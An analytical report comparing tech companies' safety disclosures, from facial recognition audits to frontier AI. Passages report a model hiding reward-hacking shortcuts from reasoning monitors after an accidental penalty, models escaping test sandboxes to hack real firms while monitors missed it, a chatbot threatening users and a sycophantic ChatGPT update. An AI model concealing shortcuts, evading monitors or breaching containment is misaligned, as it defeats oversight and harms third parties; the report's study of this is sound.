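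In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, accused Google of breaking the promises it made to governments when it signed the commitments in Seoul in 2024. According to Nolan, the commitments asked companies to disclose what their models can do and to be transparent about risk assessments and their results.

Google said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It later said that it was honoring the Seoul commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined its models.

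Whether Google broke the commitments depends on whether they required transparency at the time of release. The Seoul text can be read Google's way, but the purpose of the promise counts against that reading. A risk assessment is most useful before people start using a model, and ordinary users could already use this one. Calling the release experimental did not make the model less capable. Google used that label to argue that an expectation didn't apply, as YouTube did when it called itself a streaming service.

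OpenAI also published some of its cards late, and xAI released Grok 4 without one, so the lapse looks more like an industry-wide habit of rushing releases than a problem specific to Google.

### A training error that Google disclosed

Google's safety reporting had changed considerably by its next generation of models. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, 2026, as "rolling out soon." Google made it generally available on October 13 and published a post about the model's safety the same day. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with sections on independent outside testing for several of these risks.

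Because SB 53 was in force by then, the prompt publication is weak evidence of candor. The more interesting disclosure concerns a mistake.

During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high grade without doing the task, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch such shortcuts. Penalizing a model for writing about shortcuts may stop it from taking them, but it is risky because the model may instead keep taking them without mentioning them.

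*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning in one training run. According to the report's figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the use of words related to hacking fell by 61 percent, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

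Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, a 26 percent increase. The number it didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from 112 to about 459. Someone who only read the reasoning would have seen much less talk of cheating and might have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

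The disclosure deserves credit because outsiders could not have discovered the error, and other developers can learn from it. But the run was small and not part of any production model, so admitting the mistake did not threaten a release. The disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of candor than an admission about Gemini 4 Argon itself would have been.

A long report also cannot include tests that nobody has invented yet. Cheng notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the relevant benchmark didn't exist. If a model can control its written reasoning, reading that reasoning is a less reliable safety check.

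### Is Alphabet the right unit?

| | Waymo | YouTube | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a US regulator withdraw permission to operate? | Yes, California did so for freeways | No | No |
| Must it report incidents? | Yes, individual crashes | Annual risk reports in the EU | Serious incidents in California, since January 2026 |
| Who runs it? | Its own management | Google | Google |
| What does it disclose? | Detailed crash narratives and studies, but not school bus counts | Its own summary figures | A late, thin card in 2025; a detailed report in 2026 |

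DeepMind's disclosure was more like YouTube's than Waymo's in 2025, but in October 2026 it was more like Waymo's, with detailed results that included an unflattering one. Sharing a chief executive did not make DeepMind's conduct the same as YouTube's. A single grade for Alphabet would have been a poor predictor of how any of the three units behaved.

None of the features in the table explains the differences alone. A reporting duty cannot explain Waymo's narratives, because Tesla has the same duty and redacted its own. The risk of losing a license does not guarantee honesty. Cruise needed the same California permits as Waymo, and the state suspended Cruise's in October 2023, accusing the company of withholding video of a crash that had injured a pedestrian. The suspension did give Waymo a reason to be open with regulators. The new California law probably explains why DeepMind's 2026 report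 was on time, but it is unlikely to have required an account of a failed training run. A more plausible explanation is that DeepMind and Waymo both employ researchers who build their reputations by publishing, including about failures, but three units are too few to test that idea.

The subsidiary's own record is therefore the better starting point for predicting its conduct, but the parent also matters. Google decides when Gemini ships and how much money DeepMind gets, and the late model card in 2025 shows what can happen when Google is racing its rivals. Good reports from DeepMind are also not enough, since Google has confirmed that Gemini entered real companies' systems during tests.

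Even if Google handled Gemini much as Waymo has handled its cars, that would be only partly reassuring. Waymo published careful studies and detailed crash reports, but it kept its cars on freeways through eight incidents until California ordered them off. No US regulator yet has the power to restrict Gemini in the same way.

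## Facial recognition: how companies answered findings of error and misuse

Tesla, Meta and Waymo faced different complaints at different times, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their conduct came from the companies themselves. Facial recognition allows a better comparison because in 2018 two researchers reported the same kind of error in three companies' products. A follow-up study tested all three companies' products again, along with those of two other companies.

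### What Gender Shades measured

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that classifies a photographed face as male or female. This task is simpler than identifying the person, but companies sold it alongside other facial analysis tools.

The existing test sets mostly showed people with light skin (80 percent in one, 86 percent in another), so a company's system could score well on them even if it failed on almost everyone with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers labeled the three lightest types "lighter" and the three darkest "darker."

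In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. They picked Microsoft and IBM for their market share, and Face++ to see whether software developed in Asia made different mistakes. These are the percentages of faces that each service got wrong:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
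|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

IBM's error rate for darker women was closer to the 50 percent expected from random guessing than to its error rate for lighter men. Such gaps aren't visible in overall accuracy figures. Microsoft's software was almost 94 percent accurate overall, even though it misclassified one in five darker women.

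Some of the African portraits were worse photographs, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people with a wide range of skin types, and the gap remained. Every error Microsoft's software made on those portraits involved a darker-skinned woman. The study doesn't establish the cause. A likely one is that the training data included too few darker-skinned women, but none of the companies disclosed what data they had used.

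### The second audit

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the results became public. Within seven months all three had released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon, which was promoting its Rekognition service to police, and Kairos, a small company that had publicly welcomed the first audit.

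| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

Amazon's and Kairos's systems made no errors on lighter-skinned men. On darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate in 2018 was about the same as IBM's and Face++'s before the first audit.

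The three companies might have fixed the problem without the audit, since the whole industry was improving at the time. But Amazon had at least as much money and talent as they did, and its software still made this error more than a year after the first test, which is fairly good evidence that being named mattered. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and either might have improved a great deal from an even worse start. The researchers also chose which companies to audit, so the two groups may have differed from the beginning.

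The companies' systems may also have improved more on this test than on faces in general. The companies did not have the test set, but the paper described it well enough for anyone to collect similar portraits from parliamentary websites.

The companies' speed and public statements were also poor guides to how much their software improved. IBM looked the most responsive of the three. It released a new version after 66 days, compared with about 190 for Microsoft and Face++, and published its Principles for Trust and Transparency that May. Yet its software improved the least and still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women. Face++ looked the least responsive, with little or no public comment in English, though it may have said more in Chinese. But it cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by more than 30 percentage points.

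Microsoft's public claims were more accurate. In June 2018 it announced that it had cut errors on people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. The follow-up found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by a factor of about 14, so the announcement was somewhat flattering but broadly accurate. Microsoft had a reason to take the criticism well, since Gebru worked in its research division when the first paper came out.

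IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker women on its own copy of the test, about a fifth of what outside auditors measured. Both numbers can be right, because IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Suppose the software classifies 100 faces. It is that confident about 60 and gets two of them wrong, and it gets 15 of the other 40 wrong. IBM's method would give an error rate of 3.3 percent and the auditors' method 17 percent. IBM's figure is useful to customers who discard every answer below that confidence level, but it would badly mislead anyone else.

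After companies fixed gender classification, facial recognition still made more errors on some racial groups than on others. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published a study of 189 algorithms. Among those that checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

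### Amazon's objections

Amazon publicly disputed the follow-up. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at its cloud division, argued in January 2019 that the researchers had tested an outdated version of Rekognition and had treated guessing a person's sex as the same task as identifying that person. He also said Amazon had run its own test on more than 12,000 images and found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

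Wood was right that classifying gender and identifying a person are different tasks, and an error in the first does not lead to an arrest. But NIST later found large racial differences in identification too, so the audit had been a useful warning. The complaint that the audit tested an old version is weaker, because customers were using that version until Amazon updated Rekognition in November 2018, three months after the test. Outsiders could not check Amazon's own results because the company did not release the images. Microsoft submitted algorithms to NIST's 2019 study, but Amazon did not, saying that a cloud service did not fit the test's format.

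An earlier dispute was similar. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted any match with a confidence of 80 percent, while police should require at least 95 percent, which it later raised to 99. A higher threshold does reduce false matches, but 80 percent was Amazon's default setting. In 2019 a sheriff's office in Oregon that Amazon had presented as a model customer told reporters that it set no threshold.

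Like Tesla, Amazon blamed its customers for a kind of misuse that its own default setting had made easy.

### What is left of the 2020 pledges

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, all three US companies restricted their facial recognition business within four days of each other.

| | Pledge in June 2020 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | No more general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software | Won a British government contract in 2023, worth about £55 million, for a biometric system that includes face matching |
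| Amazon | No police use of Rekognition for one year | Extended the pause indefinitely in 2021; the FBI disclosed in 2024 that it was starting to use Rekognition |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police departments until a national law governs the technology | Limited facial recognition to approved customers in 2022; banned US police from using its OpenAI service for it in 2024 |

All three pledges are apparently still in force in 2026, but each is narrower than it sounded. IBM's promise covers only "general-purpose" facial recognition, and the company said its British contract was consistent with that promise. Amazon's pause covers only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. When the FBI's plans became public, Amazon said that Rekognition has many features besides face comparison and that there was no evidence of a breach.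 Microsoft's pledge named police departments but not federal agencies. Emails the ACLU obtained showed that Microsoft had earlier promoted its software to the Drug Enforcement Administration.

In 2022 Microsoft also went beyond its pledge by starting to withdraw the features that guess a person's sex, age and emotions. These included the sex-guessing feature that *Gender Shades* had tested, even though Microsoft had largely fixed it.

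The pledges are poor evidence about the companies' character, because the company that had fought the audit made nearly the same promise as the two that had accepted it. All three made their pledges in the same week, under the same public pressure, and gave up a business that was small for each of them. Police could still buy facial recognition from specialist suppliers. This favors the view that a company's conduct depends on its circumstances, at least for promises that require little sacrifice.

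### Consent and Meta's face database

Pressure to fix these errors gave companies a reason to collect more faces without consent. IBM assembled about a million photographs from Flickr to make its training data more diverse, without asking the people in them. Microsoft had built a set of ten million pictures from the web and took it down in 2019 after the press drew attention to it.

Meta, then called Facebook, spent almost five years fighting a lawsuit alleging that it had collected face data without consent before it offered to settle. From about 2010, Facebook suggested names for the people in users' photographs by comparing each face with stored templates. An Illinois law of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting such data, and sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Users sued in 2015. Facebook offered $550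 million after the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, but the judge thought this was too little. The final settlement, approved in February 2021, was $650 million. About 1.6 million people received at least $345 each, well below the $1,000 minimum for a single violation.

In November 2021 Meta announced that it would shut down face recognition on Facebook and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. This was a real remedy that reached far beyond Illinois and went further than the settlement required. But it took about a decade, and by then the feature had become expensive to defend. Texas still sued over the earlier years, and in July 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

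Within months, in October 2024, Meta began testing face recognition again, to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' pictures and to let people back into locked accounts. These are defensible uses, and Meta said it would delete the face data after each comparison. It left Illinois, Texas, Britain and the European Union out of the early tests. Meta had evidently learned where face recognition was legally dangerous, but the lesson was local, as Raghunandan and Ruchti found with workplace safety penalties.

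Meta's smart glasses are a harder test, because they can photograph strangers who have no Meta account and no chance to refuse. In June 2026 WIRED found that Meta had put much of an unreleased face recognition system, internally called NameTag, into an app on more than 50 million phones. The system would turn faces seen through the glasses into biometric signatures and compare them with a database on the wearer's phone. It would also crop and store the faces it failed to recognize. Meta had been adding the code since January, while saying publicly that it had made no final decision.

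Andy Stone, Meta's head of communications, said of facial recognition in the company's smart glasses app that "the feature does not exist." Meta had never switched it on, so the statement is defensible if a feature means something customers can use. But it evaded questions about what the code would do with strangers' faces, and Meta declined to answer ten such questions before a report on the code was published. A day after the report appeared, Meta removed almost all of the code but denied that the timing was related (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

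More than 70 advocacy groups had already asked Meta in April to scrap NameTag because stalkers could use it to identify strangers, according to EPIC's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* (2026). In February, The New York Times had described an internal memo that reportedly discussed launching during a "dynamic political environment" in which such groups would be distracted. If that description is accurate, someone at Meta saw the groups' opposition mainly as something to schedule the launch around.

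Meta continued the project after removing the code. In July its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was exploring several uses of face recognition in the glasses, including help for people with impaired vision (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). Telling a blind person who has walked into the room could be valuable. In August a newly published Meta patent described identifying people by their faces and assembling clips of them into a highlight reel of the wearer's evening (Cox (2026), in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*). Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is weak evidence of Meta's plans.

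Two settlements worth more than $2 billion therefore did not permanently turn Meta against face recognition, though they probably made it more careful about which faces it processes and where. This suggests that Meta responds to specific legal risks and may not apply the lessons much beyond them, including to frontier AI.

### Microsoft's and Amazon's own models

If companies keep their habits of accepting or disputing criticism, Microsoft should now be more open about its frontier models than Amazon is about its own. One reason to expect these habits to last is that Satya Nadella already ran Microsoft in 2018, and Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud division during the dispute over Rekognition, became Amazon's chief executive in 2021.

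Their safety frameworks do not differ in this way. Both companies signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework in February 2025, on schedule. Microsoft's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. It requires broad tests of ability first, then a deeper assessment of any model that does well enough on them. Amazon's covers the same weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Amazon promises not to release a model that crosses a critical threshold unless it has adequate safeguards. The weapons threshold counts only the help a model gives beyond what other public tools already offer, which creates the same loophole as the word "uniquely" in Meta's first framework.

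Both companies also joined the White House commitments of 2023, and researchers have since scored them on those commitments. Both signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025.

The companies differ more in what they publish about particular models, and in the opposite direction from what the audits would suggest. In July 2025 Amazon published a separate report on the dangerous capabilities of Nova Premier, then its most capable model. Amazon's researchers ran automated tests, had experts try to elicit harmful answers, and studied how much the model helped people with dangerous tasks. They concluded that it was safe to release. The report came more than two months after the release, and Nova Premier was not among the strongest models of its time, so reporting that it passed did little to test Amazon's honesty, but the report did give outsiders something specific to criticize.

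Microsoft began public testing of MAI-1-preview, a large language model it had trained itself, in August 2025. The announcement was short and apparently included no results on weapons or cyberattacks. Microsoft has been more thorough with its smaller Phi models, which are far less likely to be dangerous. Their technical reports include safety tests. The company also publishes a yearly report on its responsible AI work.

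Microsoft has also had more known failures. Its Bing chatbot, based on an OpenAI model, threatened and insulted users in February 2023. Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, a crude fix that worked fairly well. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, revealed that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. That year a Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the company's image generator made violent and sexualized pictures, after warning Microsoft internally for about three months. Microsoft blocked some of the prompts within days of the press coverage.

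The India test is the most informative of these because the board existed to review this kind of deployment. The company had responded well to an outside audit in 2018, but four years later it skipped the board's review while rushing to compete with Google.

This does not show that Amazon is the safer developer. Far more people use Microsoft's chatbots than Amazon's models, so Microsoft's mistakes are more likely to become public. Both companies also depend heavily on models from other labs, which do much of the safety testing. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and Amazon to Anthropic's. The evidence covers only two companies and a handful of documents, and different people run the AI teams, so it is too limited to show that either company's response to the audit predicted its frontier conduct. It also doesn't support the idea that the company that accepted criticism would later be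 more careful.

The audits are more useful as a model of how to get better evidence. Raji and Buolamwini could show which companies had fixed their software because independent researchers had run the same test before and after, named the companies, and kept the test images private. They needed no permission because they used the services as ordinary customers would. An outsider can test a frontier model's honesty or resistance to manipulation in much the same way. Testing whether it would help with a biological weapon is harder because the developer's terms forbid such requests. The version without safeguards is also the most informative one to test, and only evaluators approved by the company can use it.

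## Comparing the companies, including those with no earlier products

The other companies' records are as mixed as those of Microsoft and Amazon. Alphabet has two rows in the table because Waymo and YouTube behaved so differently.

| Earlier product (developer) | How soon it acted | Unforced disclosure | Did the remedy work? | Public claims | Regulators, courts and critics | Frontier conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
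| Tesla driver assistance (xAI) | Fast on cheap fixes, slow on Autopilot | Very little | Unknown for Autopilot | Often too favorable | Disputes most findings | No model card for Grok 4; partial fix for sexualized images; open system prompts |
| Meta's feeds and face recognition (Meta) | Years | Little before leaks and lawsuits | Too early to tell for teenagers | Misleading, according to two juries | Fights for years, then settles | Fuller documents since April 2026, including an unflattering outside finding |
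| Waymo robotaxis (Google DeepMind) | Weeks or months | Detailed crash reports | Two faults recurred | Mostly careful | Mostly cooperative | Late model card in 2025; detailed report in 2026 |
| YouTube recommendations (Google DeepMind) | Years | Its own summary figures | Partly | Hard to check | Disputes outside tests | As for Waymo |
| Microsoft face analysis (Microsoft) | About six months | Its improved error rates | Yes | Broadly accurate | Accepted the audit | Skipped a safety board's review; few results for its own large model |
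| Amazon face analysis (Amazon) | Months | Results without the test images | Unclear | Hard to check | Contested the audit | Report on dangerous capabilities, two months after release |

Each entry is a judgment, and a reasonable person could judge several differently. The last column is the hardest to compare fairly because it describes different events at different companies. Two groups of researchers have avoided that problem by asking the same questions about many developers.

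### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and how it protects whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

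| | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both changes look larger in the ranks than in the grades. Meta improved by one step, from D to D+, while xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai slipped from D. xAI's score is only 0.23 below that of Z.ai, in fifth place, which is less than one grade step. xAI also didn't return the institute's survey this time, which is one of the 37 indicators, and a company that doesn't answer gives the reviewers less information to credit.

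Meta got its best grade for its written safety framework. Its grade for current harms was much lower, as its record on Instagram would suggest. But that grade also covers matters such as watermarking and military work, so it is a rough measure of how Meta treats its users.

The institute concedes that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The reviewers also know which company's evidence they are grading. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which had signed the May letter warning SpaceX's prospective investors about xAI. Revanur may have graded xAI fairly, but any reviewer would already have an opinion of Grok or Instagram. Because one new indicator covers serious incidents involving a company's AI products, a reviewer who marks Meta down for harm to teenagers may be using its earlier record to grade its frontier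 conduct. If so, the two will match partly because the grade already includes the record.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This finding is more useful for prediction than the index's ranks. The four companies have very different earlier records, and two have none, yet they all moved in the same direction within a fairly short time. Competition explains this shift much better than the companies' character does.

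### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that most of them made in 2023, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. News reports, leaks and outside tests did not count. xAI did not sign, so it has no score.

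OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Anthropic had 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. The other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only in July 2024, so it had much less time to publish anything.

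Membership in the forum directly explains only a little of the gap. It earned most of the members a point for sharing information about risks, but one point is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the groups' averages differ by about 34. The forum's members are the companies that build the largest models, and they have the staff to document what they do.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, or about seven per company, before the whole team settled each disagreement. Google leads Microsoft by one point. The paper also gives two averages for how well companies protect their model weights, 17 percent and 22.9 percent. They differ only because Palantir, a data analysis company, has zero in the text and full marks in the table.

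A company can also score well despite bad conduct. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations, though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They credited constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them, so Meta's point doesn't conflict with a New Mexico jury's finding that it misled the public about children's safety.

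The index and the White House study agree fairly well. Both rank OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google, and Google ahead of Meta. But both rely heavily on what companies publish, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they were independent tests.

### What four or five companies can show

Suppose someone ranks four companies by their earlier records and again by their frontier conduct. The second ranking has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so if the records were unrelated, the rankings would still match perfectly one time in 24. If rankings that differed by a single swap between neighbors also counted as a match, four of the 24 orders would pass, or one in six. With five companies there are 120 possible orders, so the chance of a perfect match falls to one in 120.

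Four of the companies with earlier products have scores in the White House study. Someone who judges Alphabet by Waymo might rank their earlier records as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta. Among these four, the study puts Google first, Microsoft second, and Amazon and Meta tied for third. The match is consistent with the prediction, but a random ranking would have a one in 12 chance of matching too, because the tie allows two of the 24 possible orders to fit.

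The match also depends on judging Alphabet by Waymo. Someone who judges it by YouTube might well rank Microsoft and Amazon ahead of Google, and the match would disappear. An analyst who can try both versions has a one in six chance of finding a match when no relationship exists.

Adding xAI doesn't strengthen the evidence much. No single measure covers all five companies, but one could add xAI to the end of the White House order, since the index places it below Meta. If Tesla's earlier record is the worst of the five, the resulting match would occur by chance only once in 60 times. But that figure doesn't account for the analyst's choices of whether to judge Alphabet by Waymo or YouTube and whether to rank Tesla above or below Meta. With those four versions to choose from, a match would occur by chance once in 15 times, even before allowing for the decision to combine two measures made 18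 months apart.

The index's rankings have also changed in a way that the companies' earlier records don't explain. xAI ranked above Meta in the winter 2025 edition but below it six months later. In the meantime, Meta had lost two trials over harm to young people, which should have lowered expectations of it.

If the rankings didn't match, that would prove just as little, because a weak relationship usually wouldn't show up among so few companies. The restatement research compared rates of 22 and 30 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference like that at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about 470 companies with a bad record and 470 without one, and there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers in the world. The rankings are compatible with a modest link between earlier and later conduct, and also with no link.

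OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with no earlier products, took the top two places on both measures. By chance alone, two particular companies would take the top two places one time in ten among the five companies in the index's table, and one time in 15 among the forum's six members. The lack of old habits might explain their lead, but so could other differences. Both companies recruited staff by promising safety, and they had fewer other products to distract them or attract complaints.

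### The same testing failure at four companies

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are frontier AI's closest equivalent to the face analysis audits, because they show how several companies responded to a similar problem in the same few months.

Many of the cases involved Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers. Some of its test environments had internet access when they should have been sealed, and models that had been told they were in a simulation attacked real targets. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular described the breaches at all four companies as a single issue and told the developers in late July. In a separate, more serious case, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment and broke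 into Hugging Face.

| | When it learned | When it went public | What came just before | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 19–20, with missed signs from late May | July 21 | Hugging Face's announcement of July 16 | First findings, then a technical report and an outside investigation in August |
| Anthropic | July 23–24 | July 30 | OpenAI's disclosure | A detailed account, later a full transcript and a longer analysis |
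| Meta | Late July | August 5 | A press report | A short statement and a promise of a full retrospective |
| Google | Late July | September 18 | A press report | A short statement |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the intrusion one day after connecting it to its own models, but Hugging Face, the victim, had already announced it. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI security engineer Michael Dalton told a conference that staff did not realize the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure. These accounts could both be true, because OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the announcement may have helped staff understand what they were seeing.

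OpenAI's later report is better evidence of candor. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and that some of the early signs should have triggered a faster response. It also said that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in, but had not been running on these tests. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering either fact. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, published their own investigation on the same day.

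Anthropic's disclosure was the least forced of the four. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched 141,006 test runs after reading about OpenAI's case and found three incidents. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search, and within four days it had told the affected organizations it could reach. It published after a week. Neither of the two organizations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

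But Anthropic had missed these incidents for months and might have gone on missing them if OpenAI had said nothing. Its first explanation was also too favorable. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation because it now thought the models had dismissed good evidence that their targets were real. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

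Meta and Google apparently learned of their cases from Irregular. Anthropic had alerted Irregular on July 27, so Anthropic's search may well be why either company found out. Meta confirmed its incident after The Information published *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. It told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement very brief and vague. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta that such errors are unacceptable when the stakes are so high, and called for federal rules on containment and disclosure.

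Google did not disclose that Gemini had broken into three companies in May until The Wall Street Journal reported it. It had believed that the incidents did not require public disclosure (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). Google has a reasonable defense. It contacted the affected companies, and its model stopped when it recognized that they were real (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). It was probably also right about the law, since California did not consider even OpenAI's case reportable. But if disclosure was voluntary, Google's silence is more informative about its candor. By September three competitors had already admitted similar incidents, so Google would have risked little by doing the same.

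Meta has behaved as its record on Instagram would suggest. Google behaved more like YouTube than like Waymo. The two companies with no earlier products published more than Meta and Google, and sooner, although a split like that among four companies would occur by chance one time in six. The incidents also differed in severity, and OpenAI could hardly have avoided disclosing the Hugging Face incident.

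Incident counts, like crash counts, depend on how hard a company looks for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth case only because it kept searching, and it then scanned about 481 million transcripts for more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced six new incidents in September, along with a new process for staff to report safety problems.

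### What the companies changed afterwards

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also began monitoring the written reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If a severe alarm goes off, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

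Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar changes. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment, and it asked outside testers to check for internet access before every test. Google's statement mentions changes that Irregular made to its own testing.

It is too early to say how well these remedies work, but some of the evidence is discouraging. When Anthropic recreated part of the worst incident in a simulation, its newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, while the model involved in the incident did so roughly 80 percent of the time. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors would have missed that incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the events as not real. At OpenAI, a research model gained limited internet access again in September, so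 the July fixes had not closed every route. OpenAI accepted a significant delay when it found out. It stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### OpenAI's record with ChatGPT

It is sensible to start by assuming that a company with no earlier record is about as careful as the average developer, since having no record is not the same as having a clean one. The company's own conduct should then change that estimate. OpenAI has sold chatbots long enough to have been through several cases much like those of the older companies.

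In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The chatbot praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two explanations. In the longer one, it admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because users in trials seemed to like it. Its release process had no specific test for flattery. The remedy was quick and effective, and the account was unusually frank, but this was an easy case because users were already mocking the update and OpenAI could simply restore the previous version.

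The lawsuits over suicides are a harder test. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls the next month. But in court it denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

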